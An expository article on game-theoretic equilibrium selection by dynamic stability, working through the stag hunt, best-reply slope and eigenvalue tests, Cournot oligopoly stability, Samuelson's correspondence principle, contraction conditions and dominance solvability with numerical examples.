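# Selecting among equilibria by dynamic stability

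## What is a best-reply map, and why can it have several fixed points?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. Its most widely used solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the players may care a great deal which one occurs. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which one to expect. One approach is to test an equilibrium for dynamic stability by disturbing it slightly, working out how the players would respond, and checking whether their responses lead back to it.

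### Best replies and fixed points

A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. The payoff to a mixed strategy is the average payoff it yields.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies that "counters" itself. A combination counters the current one if each player's strategy in it gives that player the highest payoff obtainable against what the others are currently doing.

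The best-reply map B takes what everyone is doing now, x, to what each player would most like to do in response, B(x). The Nash equilibria are the fixed points of this map, the states with B(x) = x. When several replies tie for best, B(x) is a set, and the condition becomes that x belongs to B(x), which is how Sorin (2021) writes it. One of the equilibria in the example below exists only because of a tie.

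The example comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, about hunters who need one another to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put numbers on it for two hunters:

| Own choice | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Suppose one hunter expects the other to play Stag with probability q. Stag then earns 4q on average and Hare earns 3, so Stag is the best reply when q is above 3/4 and Hare is when q is below it. At 3/4 they tie, and every mixture of the two is a best reply.

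The game has exactly three equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other. If either hunter plays Stag with probability below 3/4, the other's best reply is to play Hare for certain, and the best reply to that is also Hare, so the only equilibrium here is for both to play Hare. Similarly, if either plays Stag with probability above 3/4, the only equilibrium is for both to play Stag. The only remaining case is that both play Stag with probability exactly 3/4. This is also an equilibrium, because each hunter is then indifferent between Stag and Hare and has no reason to change.

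Much of the work on stability replaces the two hunters with a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets out the general version. Each member plays Stag or Hare outright, and a single number x, the share playing Stag, describes the whole state. A randomly drawn partner plays Stag with probability x, so the arithmetic stays the same:

- B(x) = 0 if x < 3/4
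- B(x) = any value from 0 to 1 if x = 3/4
- B(x) = 1 if x > 3/4

The fixed points are x = 0, x = 3/4 and x = 1. At x = 3/4, three quarters of the population hunts stag and one quarter hunts hare, so no individual has to randomize. Everyone earns 3 on average.

### Why there are three

On a plot of B(x) against x, the fixed points are where the graph of B meets the diagonal, the line on which the reply equals the current state. In the stag hunt, the graph stays at 0 until x = 3/4, rises vertically to 1, and stays there until x = 1. It meets the diagonal at three points, where x is 0, 3/4 and 1.

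A graph that runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge without a gap must cross or touch the diagonal, so the map has at least one fixed point. Nash's existence proof uses a similar argument in many dimensions. He showed that the set of best replies is always convex and that the graph of the map is closed. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, but the proof doesn't limit how many there are.

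The stag hunt has several fixed points because B rises with x. The more hunters go after the stag, the better it is to join them. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Cooper and John (1988) used it in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* to explain how an economy can get stuck in a bad state. They found that it can produce multiple equilibria, often ones that everybody ranks the same way.

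By contrast, the best-reply map of the Hawk-Dove game, which Sandholm also describes, has only one fixed point in a single population. Two animals contest a resource of value v, and each can display or escalate. If both escalate, the loser's payoff is −c, where c is greater than v. Escalating is the best reply when few others escalate but not when many do, so the best-reply graph falls as the share of escalators grows and crosses the diagonal at a share of v/c.

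A rising best-reply map can also have only one fixed point. If the payoff to Hare were 5 instead of 3, Hare would be the best reply whatever the other players did, and x = 0 would be the only equilibrium. Complementarity allows several fixed points, but whether they exist depends on the payoffs.

### Strict, mixed, payoff-dominant, risk-dominant

A lone hunter who switches to Stag at x = 0 gets 0 instead of 3, and one who switches to Hare at x = 1 gets 3 instead of 4. Both points are strict equilibria, meaning that any player would do worse by switching alone. The only best reply to a strict equilibrium is that equilibrium itself.

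The state x = 3/4 is a mixed equilibrium, in which some player randomises or, in the population version, the population divides between actions. A player there would lose nothing by switching between the actions in use. In the 1994 Nobel prize seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi pointed out that a player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria "potentially unstable".

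The strict equilibria can also be compared by payoff dominance and risk dominance. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than the other equilibria do. Here that is all-Stag, which gives each player 4, while all-Hare gives 3. In a symmetric two-action coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against an even split of opponents. Against an even split, Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 3, so all-Hare is risk-dominant. More generally, Sandholm calculates that if Hare always yields h and a successful stag hunt yields s, Stag is risk-dominant only when s exceeds 2h.

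An equivalent test multiplies, for each equilibrium, what one player would lose by leaving it by what the other would lose. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) uses this version. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 at all-Hare and 1 × 1 = 1 at all-Stag.

Sensible players might not choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson give the example of a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the best equilibrium for both players, but van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after talking it over. They also note that Harsanyi and Selten, who ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, knew the justification was questionable.

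### What Nash's condition leaves open

The condition that x belongs to B(x) tests each state separately, and a state either satisfies it or does not. All three equilibria of the stag hunt satisfy it, so it cannot rank them.

Having several equilibria does no harm in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because, as Nash noted, any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. In other games, the payoffs can differ. Mailath (1998) contrasts games with the competitive markets of standard economics, whose many equilibria almost always share properties such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game often differ dramatically, so game theorists have to address the question of selection, which market theorists can ignore.

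Having several equilibria also undermines one of the main arguments for expecting equilibrium at all. In his doctoral thesis, which Kuhn and colleagues quote at length, Nash argued that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce it, and that knowing it should not lead them to act against it. A prediction with these properties has to be a Nash equilibrium, but the argument assumes uniqueness. A hunter who knows only that rational hunters play some equilibrium still doesn't know whether to bring a deer spear or a snare.

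The thesis contains a second argument, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation and never published elsewhere. It drops the assumption that players understand the game. Large populations play repeatedly, and participants learn from experience how well each action does. If the frequency of each action has settled down, people will be using only actions that are optimal against those frequencies, so the frequencies form an equilibrium. This interpretation best suits a study of stability, but it assumes that play settles down. It doesn't establish whether play would ever reach a given equilibrium, or return to it after a shock.

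Choosing among equilibria involves ruling out those that fail some reasonable requirement and then picking one of those that remain. Refinements, stricter solution concepts that discard some Nash equilibria as unreasonable, can rule out equilibria but cannot pick one in the stag hunt. According to van Damme and Carlsson, strict equilibria survive every established refinement, so a refinement could at most remove x = 3/4 and would leave both Stag and Hare. Some tests of dynamic stability also only rule out equilibria, while others pick one. Picking one has proved much harder, and Staudigl (2012) wrote in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* that there was still no generally accepted theory of equilibrium selection.

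### Four things to disturb

"Stable" can mean quite different things depending on what the theorist disturbs. The literature disturbs four things:

- The current state. Move a few hunters from one action to the other and change nothing else. A stable equilibrium is one to which play returns.
- The reply rule. Let players choose the better action usually but not always, as under the logit reply, a noisy best reply that chooses better actions more often. An equilibrium survives if the noisy map has a fixed point close by, which closes in on the equilibrium as the noise shrinks.
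- The payoffs or strategies of the game. Alter them slightly and solve the game again. The altered game should have an equilibrium near the original one.
- Play itself, through mistakes that recur. Players keep making occasional errors for ever, and the errors sometimes carry the population from one equilibrium to another. What counts is whether play still spends a positive share of its time at the equilibrium as errors become vanishingly rare.

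More than one of these approaches involves mistakes, which causes confusion. Selten's trembling-hand perfection, a well-known refinement, supposes that players make mistakes with small probabilities, but it belongs with the approaches that change the game. The theorist writes the mistakes into the rules, finds the equilibria of the new game, and lets the probabilities go to zero. This involves no change over time, but recurring mistakes happen one after another in a population with a history, and an unlucky run can move everyone from Stag to Hare.

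Even within one heading, the details can decide the answer, as Van Damme and Carlsson show for payoffs. Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, and hunting it alone yields nothing. The value of a hare varies from forest to forest, and each hunter estimates it with a small private error. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare. A hunter whose estimate is just under 4 sees a fair chance that the partner's is above 4, and so hunts hare too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until it reaches 2. A hunter with an estimate of 2 thinks the partner's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so hunting stag is worth half of 4, the same as the hare. If a hare is worth 3, both hunters hunt hare.

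The uncertainty could instead come from an occasional, more valuable hare. An ordinary hare is worth 3, but each hunter independently has a small probability ε of finding one worth more than 4. A hunter who sees only an ordinary hare expects the partner to hunt stag with probability 1 − ε, so Stag earns 4(1 − ε) on average. That is at least 3 when ε is no more than 1/4, so hunting stag together remains an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right disturbance depends on the situation.

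The same sensitivity appears when players keep making mistakes. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies games in which the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the one that best protects against the worst an opponent might do. In the long run, sufficiently risk-seeking players end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse players end up at the safer one.

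Disturbing the current state is the simplest of the four and stays closest to the best-reply map. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts near it stays near it and returns to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which play converges to it. Both definitions need a rule for how play changes, so suppose that each day a tenth of the hunters reconsider and switch to the best reply to the current state. From x = 0.7, the best reply is Hare, and the share playing Stag falls to 0.63, then 0.567, and so on towards 0. From x = 0.8, the best reply is Stag, and the share rises to 0.82, then 0.838, and so on towards 1.

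All-Hare and all-Stag are therefore asymptotically stable, while x = 3/4 is unstable because any small displacement from it grows. For smoother maps, stability depends on how steeply B rises at the equilibrium. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, describes an unstable equilibrium of this kind as a tipping point between stable ones. Here it separates the two basins, with every state below 3/4 leading to all-Hare and every state above it to all-Stag. All-Stag, the payoff-dominant equilibrium, has the smaller basin, a quarter of the line. Once the population has settled on Hare, small displacements won't move it to Stag. Skyrms concludes that hunters can't get from the Hare equilibrium to the Stag equilibrium under this sort of adjustment.

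## When does a small displacement from equilibrium die out?

In the stag hunt, the graph of B is flat at both stable equilibria and vertical at the unstable one. Most best-reply maps have slopes in between. Suppose B is smooth near an equilibrium x*, and let the reply slope B′ be how much the best reply moves when others' behaviour moves by one small unit from x*. Close to x* the graph is nearly a straight line, so when the current state is a distance e from x*, the best reply is about B′e from x*. Whether e dies out depends on B′ and on how players move towards their best replies.

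### The slope test in one dimension

Under the simplest rule, everyone jumps to the best reply at once, so the next state is B(x) and each round multiplies the displacement by roughly B′. After t rounds the displacement is roughly (B′)ᵗe, which shrinks to zero if B′ is between −1 and 1. A slope of 0.5 or −0.5 halves the displacement each round, while a slope of 2 or −2 doubles it. If the slope is negative, play also switches to the other side of the equilibrium each round.

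Players could instead adjust gradually, moving towards the best reply at a speed proportional to the distance still to go:

dx/dt = B(x) − x

This is the basic form of the best-response dynamic. The displacement now follows de/dt = (B′ − 1)e, so after time t its initial value has been multiplied by exp((B′ − 1)t). It shrinks whenever B′ is below 1, even if B′ is very negative. When B′ is negative, the best reply moves back towards the state as the state moves towards it, and both converge to x* without overshooting.

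Between these two rules, players might move a fraction λ of the way to the best reply each round. The arithmetic is the same if a fraction λ of a population switches each round, like the tenth of the hunters who reconsidered each day. Each round multiplies the displacement by 1 − λ(1 − B′). The displacement dies out if this factor is between −1 and 1, which is true when B′ is below 1 and λ is below 2/(1 − B′). If B′ is −3, for example, λ must be below 1/2.

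If B′ is above 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every λ, so slower adjustment can't stabilize the equilibrium. Such an equilibrium is unstable under all three rules, whereas one with B′ below −1 is unstable only if players adjust too fast.

The test is local and covers only small displacements, whereas a contraction map returns play to equilibrium from any starting state. The test also leaves out slopes of exactly 1 and −1, where stability depends on how B curves.

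### A tipping point

*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) studies people who choose between two actions and care about what others choose. The actions are −1 and +1, and m is the average choice. Private tastes vary, so the average reply rises smoothly with m. In the standard version, with no average bias towards either action, the best-reply map is B(m) = tanh(Jm), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1 and J measures how strongly people want to match others.

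With J = 1.5, the equilibrium condition m = tanh(1.5m) has three solutions: 0 and about ±0.859. The slope of tanh(1.5m) at a fixed point is 1.5(1 − m²), which is 1.5 at m = 0 and about 0.39 at the other two, so the outer equilibria are stable and the middle one is unstable.

Suppose a few more people than usual pick +1, and m rises from 0 to 0.1. Successive best replies take it to 0.149, 0.220, 0.318 and 0.444, and eventually to 0.859. Similarly, a starting value of −0.1 leads to −0.859. Displacements around the upper equilibrium die out quickly. If m starts at 0.9, which is 0.041 too high, the next three rounds reduce the gap to 0.015, 0.006 and 0.002.

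The state m = 0 is therefore a tipping point. Any positive m, however small, leads to the upper equilibrium, and any negative m leads to the lower one. This holds under gradual adjustment too, because B(m) lies above m everywhere between 0 and 0.859.

For general J, the slope at 0 is J. Below J = 1, m = 0 is stable and is the only equilibrium. Above J = 1, m = 0 becomes unstable and two stable equilibria appear, one on each side of it. This is an example of Brock and Durlauf's finding that multiple equilibria arise once social interactions pass a threshold.

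In one dimension there is always an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones like these. At a fixed point with slope below 1, the graph of B passes from above the diagonal to below it. To do so again, it must first cross back above it, with a slope of at least 1. Volpe proves a version of this result for populations with several types of people. Apart from exceptional cases, the number of equilibria is odd, and if d of them are stable under repeated best replies, at least d − 1 are unstable.

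### Many players

With several players, the displacement is a list of numbers, one for each player. The reply slopes form a matrix, DB, whose entry in row i and column j is the slope of player i's reply to player j's action. A round of simultaneous jumps multiplies the displacement by DB.

Multiplying by DB only scales certain patterns of displacement, each by a number μ called an eigenvalue of the matrix. Each eigenvalue has the same role as B′ in one dimension, and a general displacement is usually a mixture of these patterns. If an eigenvalue is complex, the displacement rotates among the players as it grows or shrinks.

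Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness*, sets out both tests:

- Under simultaneous jumps, the equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1. The largest absolute value is the spectral radius, so the condition is a spectral radius below 1.
- Under gradual adjustment at a common speed, it is stable if every eigenvalue has real part below 1.

An equilibrium that passes the first test also passes the second if all players adjust at the same speed. Hefti shows that it can fail the second test if some players adjust faster than others, so the outcome depends on the speeds of adjustment as well as the slopes.

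The two tests differ sharply when one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Let player 1's reply slope be 2 and player 2's be −2. The eigenvalues are 2i and −2i, with absolute value 2 and real part 0. If player 1 starts one unit too high, simultaneous jumps put player 2 two units too low, then player 1 four units too low, then player 2 eight units too high. Under gradual adjustment, the same displacement spirals inwards and dies out.

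Volpe says that strong enough interactions of this kind rule out any locally stable equilibrium, but defines stability by repeated simultaneous best replies. The example shows that the conclusion depends heavily on that definition. The two tests agree if all the reply slopes are zero or positive, because at least one eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is then real and non-negative.

### Cournot's oligopoly

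The best-known disagreement between the tests comes from the model of competition that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Let the price be A minus total output, and let each unit cost c to make. If a firm's rivals produce R in total, producing q earns it (A − c − R − q)q, which is greatest at

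q = (A − c − R)/2

Each extra unit that rivals produce lowers a firm's best reply by half a unit, so the reply slope is −1/2. With n identical firms, each produces (A − c)/(n + 1) in equilibrium.

Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, works out the eigenvalues. One pattern has every firm one unit above equilibrium. Each firm then faces n − 1 extra units from its rivals and replies by producing (n − 1)/2 units below equilibrium, so the eigenvalue is −(n − 1)/2. In the other patterns some firms are too high and others too low, with total output unchanged. These have eigenvalue 1/2 and always die out. The first pattern decides the matter:

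| Firms | Decisive eigenvalue | If all firms jump at once | Stable if λ is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.5 | Return to equilibrium | 4/3 (so a full jump is safe) |
| 3 | −1 | Oscillate for ever | 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | Diverge | 0.8 |
| 9 | −4 | Diverge | 0.4 |

With four firms and A − c = 120, each firm produces 24 in equilibrium. If all of them start at 25, the next outputs are 22.5, 26.25 and 20.6, each 1.5 times as far from 24 as the one before. The swings can't grow indefinitely because output can't be negative, and in the ninth round the best reply hits zero. Each firm's best reply is 60 when the others produce nothing and 0 when they each produce 60, so all four alternate between 0 and 60 from then on.

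*On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proved that simultaneous best replies in the linear model end either at an equilibrium or in a two-period cycle, even if the firms' costs differ.

It seems odd that firms would keep expecting last period's output to continue when it never does. Puu supposes that they notice the two-period cycle and respond to what their rivals did two periods ago. This produces a four-period cycle, and if they learn that one, the cycle lengthens to eight. The equilibrium is the only repeating pattern that firms could predict correctly while acting on the prediction. Learning the length of the cycle therefore doesn't make their predictions correct, although Puu considers only this kind of learning.

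Small enough steps make them stable. If each firm goes a fraction λ of the way to its best reply, each round multiplies the decisive displacement by 1 − λ(n + 1)/2. This factor stays above −1 if λ is below 4/(n + 1), the limit in the table's last column. *A linear oligopoly model with adaptive expectations* contains a proof of the same limit for firms that gradually revise their forecasts of rivals' output. If firms adjust continuously, the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms, since both 1/2 and −(n − 1)/2 are below 1.

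A small displacement also dies out if firms take turns, each replying to the latest outputs. In the four-firm example, the first round moves the firms from 25 to 22.5, 23.75, 24.4 and 24.7, and after the second round they are all within half a unit of the equilibrium of 24. Hefti shows that in a game of N identical players, turn-taking and gradual adjustment have the same stability condition, which is that the slope of each player's reply to each other player must be between −1 and 1/(N − 1). Cournot's slope of −1/2 meets this condition for any number of firms. The instability occurs only when firms move simultaneously and in steps that are too large for the number of firms.

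### The argument over Cournot stability, 1960 to 1962

Theocharis published the result for two, three and more firms in 1960, assuming that all firms move fully to their best replies at the same time. According to Puu, Palander had already stated in 1939 the more general condition that the equilibrium is stable if n − 1 times the reply slope is below 1 in absolute value. Hardly any economists seem to have known of Palander's result.

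*Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012) reports that McManus and Quandt replied in 1961 that Theocharis's conclusion depended on the adjustment rule. They let each firm move continuously toward its best reply, at its own speed, and found the classical model stable for any number of firms and any speeds.

Fisher (1961), in *The Stability of the Cournot Oligopoly Solution*, reached the same conclusion but added that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers". Villanova and colleagues comment, "whatever that means", but Fisher's remark has a clear meaning when firms adjust in steps, because the limit 4/(n + 1) falls as firms enter.

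Fisher also considered marginal costs that rise with output, which make firms respond less to their rivals. If each extra unit costs d more than the one before, the reply slope becomes −1/(2 + d). With d = 2, the slope is −1/4 and the decisive eigenvalue for four firms is −3/4, so the firms converge to equilibrium even if they all jump to their best replies at once.

Hahn gave a more general condition for stability under gradual adjustment in 1962. The equilibrium is stable if a firm's marginal cost does not fall as fast as the market price when output rises. *The stability of the Cournot oligopoly model* (1985) completed Hahn's results and corrected an error in them.

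A calculation in Dindoš and Mezzetti's *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (2006) shows that Hahn's condition amounts to requiring every reply slope to be above −1. They study games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the total of everyone's actions. Under their rule, each player moves gradually towards the action x that is a best reply when the others' actions sum to the current total minus x. Adding up the players' equations gives a single equation for the total, and the solution to a single equation of this kind cannot cycle. Play therefore always reaches some equilibrium, though the starting point may determine which.

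### Samuelson's correspondence principle

Paul Samuelson used stability for a different purpose in the 1940s. Economists often want to know how an equilibrium shifts when conditions change, say when a tax rises. Samuelson's correspondence principle is the idea that an equilibrium's stability helps determine the direction of the shift.

Let θ be the condition that changes, so that an equilibrium satisfies x = B(x, θ). Write B_θ for the direct effect of θ on the best reply, holding others' behaviour fixed. A small change in θ alters x directly, and again through everyone's replies to the altered x:

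dx/dθ = B_θ + B′ · dx/dθ

Solving for the shift gives

dx/dθ = B_θ/(1 − B′)

If the equilibrium is stable under gradual adjustment, the reply slope B′ is below 1 and the denominator is positive, so the equilibrium moves in the same direction as the direct effect. Feedback doubles the direct effect when the slope is 0.5 and dampens it when the slope is negative.

In the social-interactions example, giving everyone a small private incentive h to choose +1 changes the equilibrium condition to m = tanh(1.5m + h). At the upper equilibrium, the direct effect is 0.26 and the total shift is 0.26/(1 − 0.39), or about 0.43 per unit of h. At the middle equilibrium, which is the tipping point, the total shift is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2 per unit of h. An incentive of 0.01 therefore raises the upper equilibrium by about 0.004 and lowers the tipping point by 0.02, which enlarges the upper equilibrium's basin of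 attraction. An analyst who mistook the tipping point for the equilibrium in use would wrongly predict that the incentive reduces the behaviour it encourages.

*The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan 2016) divides Samuelson's reasoning into three steps: unstable equilibria won't be observed, so the slope at any observed equilibrium has a known sign, and that sign gives the direction in which the equilibrium shifts when θ changes. The third step can fail with many players, where the shift is dx/dθ = (I − DB)⁻¹B_θ and I is the identity matrix. Stability makes the determinant of I − DB positive, but each entry of the inverse is a numerator divided by this determinant, and stability doesn't determine the signs of the numerators.

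Three players are enough for a perverse result. Measure actions as distances from the original equilibrium, and suppose the best replies are

- player 1: x₂ + θ
- player 2: −1.5x₁ + 1.5x₃
- player 3: x₂

All three eigenvalues are zero, so the equilibrium is as stable as it could be under either rule. Raising θ from 0 to 1 makes player 1 want to do more, so player 1 moves up by 1. In the next round, player 2 responds by moving down by 1.5. Players 1 and 3 both follow player 2 down, and play settles with player 1 at −0.5 and the other two at −1.5. Player 1 ends up doing less than before, although the only change was a stronger incentive to do more.

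McLennan observes that Samuelson's concrete examples all had few dimensions, and that the assumptions needed to sign the numerators quickly become complex and restrictive as dimensions are added. Arrow and Hahn wrote in their book on general equilibrium that the correspondence principle "isn't", but for a different reason. They argued that the known conditions that guarantee stability also allow some comparisons of equilibria, but are not necessary for either. McLennan finds their verdict too dismissive because the first two steps do extend to many dimensions through the fixed-point index.

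The third step also holds in games of strategic complementarity. Echenique studied these games in the early 2000s, in what McLennan considers perhaps the most important later work on the principle. If the spectral radius is below 1, the inverse of I − DB equals the sum I + DB + DB² + …, whose terms are the direct effect, the replies to it, the replies to those replies, and so on. If no reply slope is negative, no term is negative, so a change that raises some players' best replies and lowers nobody's cannot reduce anyone's equilibrium action.

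## What does a contraction condition prove?

A contraction condition covers displacements of any size, unlike the slope and eigenvalue tests. The best-reply map B is a contraction if there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two states x and y, the distance between B(x) and B(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y.

### One equilibrium, reached from anywhere

Suppose B is a contraction on a closed set of states and never leads out of that set. Then, by Banach's contraction theorem, B has exactly one fixed point in the set, and repeated best replies converge to it from every starting state there.

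If play starts anywhere and everyone replies in every round, each move is at most L times as long as the one before, so play converges to a point, which must be a fixed point. There can't be a second one, because B would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged, and a contraction has to reduce it. Each round also multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L, so after t rounds at most Lᵗ of the original distance remains.

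Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Dynamics in Games*, study play that follows a contraction only approximately. If each round's replies are off by at most δ, play ends up within δ/(1 − L) of the fixed point, where L is the contraction factor. With L = 0.5 and errors of up to one unit, this distance is at most two units.

Bounding the reply slopes is enough to show that B is a contraction, without checking every pair of states. Each player's reply has a slope with respect to each of the other players' actions. If the absolute values of these slopes sum to at most L for every player at every state, and L is below 1, then B is a contraction. The distance between two states here is the largest difference in any one player's action. If no action differs by more than e, a player's best replies to the two states differ by at most e times the bound on that player's sum,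 which gives at most Le.

Hefti notes that this condition is equivalent to diagonal dominance when each player's action is a single number. Diagonal dominance requires a player's marginal payoff to respond more to a change in the player's own action than to the same change in all the other players' actions together. In Cournot's linear model, an extra unit of a firm's own output lowers its marginal profit by 2, and an extra unit from any rival lowers it by 1. The slopes of each firm's best response sum to 1/2 in absolute value with two firms, so the condition holds, but they sum to 1 with three firms, so it fails.

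The sums of absolute reply slopes depend on the units used to measure each player's action. Suppose player 1's reply slope is 3 and player 2's is 0.1. Player 1 fails the test, but if we measure player 1's action in units five times as large, the slopes become 0.6 and 0.5 and both players pass. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a rescaled condition of this kind for games in which players have private information. Units that let every player pass exist exactly when the matrix of absolute reply slopes, or of upper bounds on them if the slopes vary, has a spectral radius below 1.

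### Why a global contraction cannot select

If B is a contraction on the whole set of states, the game has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing to select. Economists often use the theorem to prove uniqueness. *Existence and Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium* applies it to models in which firms first spend money to change their marginal costs and then compete. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Cournot's linear model has a single equilibrium for any number of firms, although B is not a contraction when there are three or more.

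In a game with several equilibria, the contraction condition must fail somewhere, and Hefti proves that it must fail at one of the equilibria. In a broad class of smooth games, every one with several equilibria has at least one equilibrium that is unstable under all of the standard adjustment rules.

Selection has to rely on a local contraction near a particular equilibrium. B is a local contraction there, for some measure of distance, exactly when the equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test for simultaneous jumps, so this adds no new criterion. But it can identify a region where convergence is certain. In the social-interactions example with B(m) = tanh(1.5m), the slope is below 0.9 everywhere from m = 0.5 to m = 1, and B maps that interval into itself. Play that starts there must converge to the upper equilibrium at 0.859. The region is smaller than the true basin of attraction, which includes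 every positive m. The lower equilibrium has a matching region, so the criterion rules out the tipping point at 0 but neither of the other two equilibria.

### Reaching equilibrium by reasoning

Contraction conditions also matter for a game that people play only once. An action is dominated if another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. A rational player won't choose a dominated action. Players who know that the others are rational can ignore the others' dominated actions, and more of their own actions may then be dominated. If repeating this process leaves one action for each player, the game is dominance solvable.

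The Cournot duopoly is a good example. Let A − c = 120, so that a firm's best reply to a rival's output R is 60 − R/2 and each firm produces 40 in equilibrium. The firms can reason as follows:

| Round | Reasoning | Outputs left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Even if the rival produces nothing, producing more than 60 lowers profit | 0 to 60 |
| 2 | The rival produces at most 60, so producing less than 30 is a mistake | 30 to 60 |
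| 3 | The rival produces at least 30, so producing more than 45 is a mistake | 30 to 45 |
| 4 | The rival produces at most 45 | 37.5 to 45 |
| 5 | The rival produces at least 37.5 | 37.5 to 41.25 |

After the first round, each round halves the interval, because the reply slope is −1/2. Only 40 survives every round.

With three firms, the process stops after round 1. Each firm knows only that its two rivals together produce between 0 and 120, and its best replies to those totals range from 0 to 60. The three-firm game still has a unique equilibrium, with each firm producing 30, but the firms can't deduce it this way.

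Moulin (1984), in *Dominance solvability and cournot stability*, proved the general results behind the example. They apply when each player chooses from a closed interval of numbers and has a continuous payoff that rises up to a single best reply and falls beyond it. As Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, explain, Moulin showed two things:

- Deleting dominated actions round by round leaves the same actions as deleting those that are not a best reply to anything the others might still do.
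- If the game is dominance solvable, simultaneous best replies converge to the equilibrium from every starting state.

The first result holds because a player's payoff falls as their action moves further from the best reply. Whatever the others do, the largest action that is ever a best reply therefore beats every larger action, and the smallest beats every smaller one. Moulin used weak dominance, in which the better action may sometimes only tie, but Borgers and Janssen note that the proofs also cover strict dominance, which is used here.

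The converse of the second result holds with two players, because the actions left after each round of deduction are the best replies to those left before, so deduction and simultaneous adjustment apply the same map. With three players the converse can fail. An example is the three-player game that gave the perverse result for Samuelson's principle, with θ set to 0 and every action restricted to the range from −1 to 1. Players 1 and 3 want to copy player 2, and player 2's best reply is −1.5x₁ + 1.5x₃, or the nearest allowed action. Under simultaneous best replies, players 1 and 3 choose the same action after one round, their effects on player 2 cancel, and all three players are at 0 within three rounds.

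Players can't eliminate any actions by reasoning in this game. Player 2 can't rule out that players 1 and 3 will choose different actions, so every action from −1 to 1 remains a best reply to some choice by the others. When players adjust to what others actually do, positive and negative slopes can cancel. When they reason about what others might do, they have to allow for the worst combination, so the absolute slopes matter, and player 2's sum to 3. If each player's absolute slopes sum to less than 1, players are guaranteed to reach the equilibrium by either adjustment or reasoning, whereas the eigenvalue test guarantees only local convergence under adjustment.

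In Cournot games of the kind that Borgers and Janssen study, the converse holds for any number of firms. If an interval of outputs survives, all the firms could alternate forever between its lowest and highest points, so simultaneous best replies would not converge from every starting point. *A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) generalizes this result to games in which each player's best reply falls as others' actions rise. Such a game is dominance solvable if and only if the map that applies B twice has a single fixed point, which rules out both two-period cycles and extra equilibria.

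### Large markets

Adding firms to a market with fixed demand can widen the range of outputs that survive deletion. Bernheim showed in 1984 that in the linear Cournot model with enough firms, every output from zero up to the monopoly output survives. This casts doubt on the common view that competition among many small firms leads to a predictable price.

Borgers and Janssen found that the conclusion depends on how the market grows. They increase the number of consumers along with the number of firms, so the price depends on average output per firm. Suppose a one-unit rise in average output lowers the price by 2, and each extra unit a firm makes costs it 1 more than the last. With N firms, the slope of a firm's reply to its rivals' average output is −2(N − 1)/(N + 4). This is −1/3 for two firms, −8/9 for five and −1 for six, so the game is dominance solvable with up to five firms but not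 with more. If the price falls by only 0.5, the slope is −0.5(N − 1)/(N + 1), which never goes below −0.5, so the game is dominance solvable with any number of firms.

As N grows, a single firm's effect on the price becomes negligible, and its best reply approaches the output it would choose if it took the price as given. Cournot adjustment then resembles the cobweb process, in which producers supply whatever would be best at last season's price. Apart from borderline cases, every market above some finite size is dominance solvable if and only if the cobweb process converges to the competitive equilibrium from every starting point.

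### When best replies rise together

Games with strategic complementarity, also called supermodular games, need no contraction condition. In these games, each player's best reply rises with the others' actions. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proved that deletion leaves each player with a highest and a lowest action, and that the highest actions together form an equilibrium, as do the lowest.

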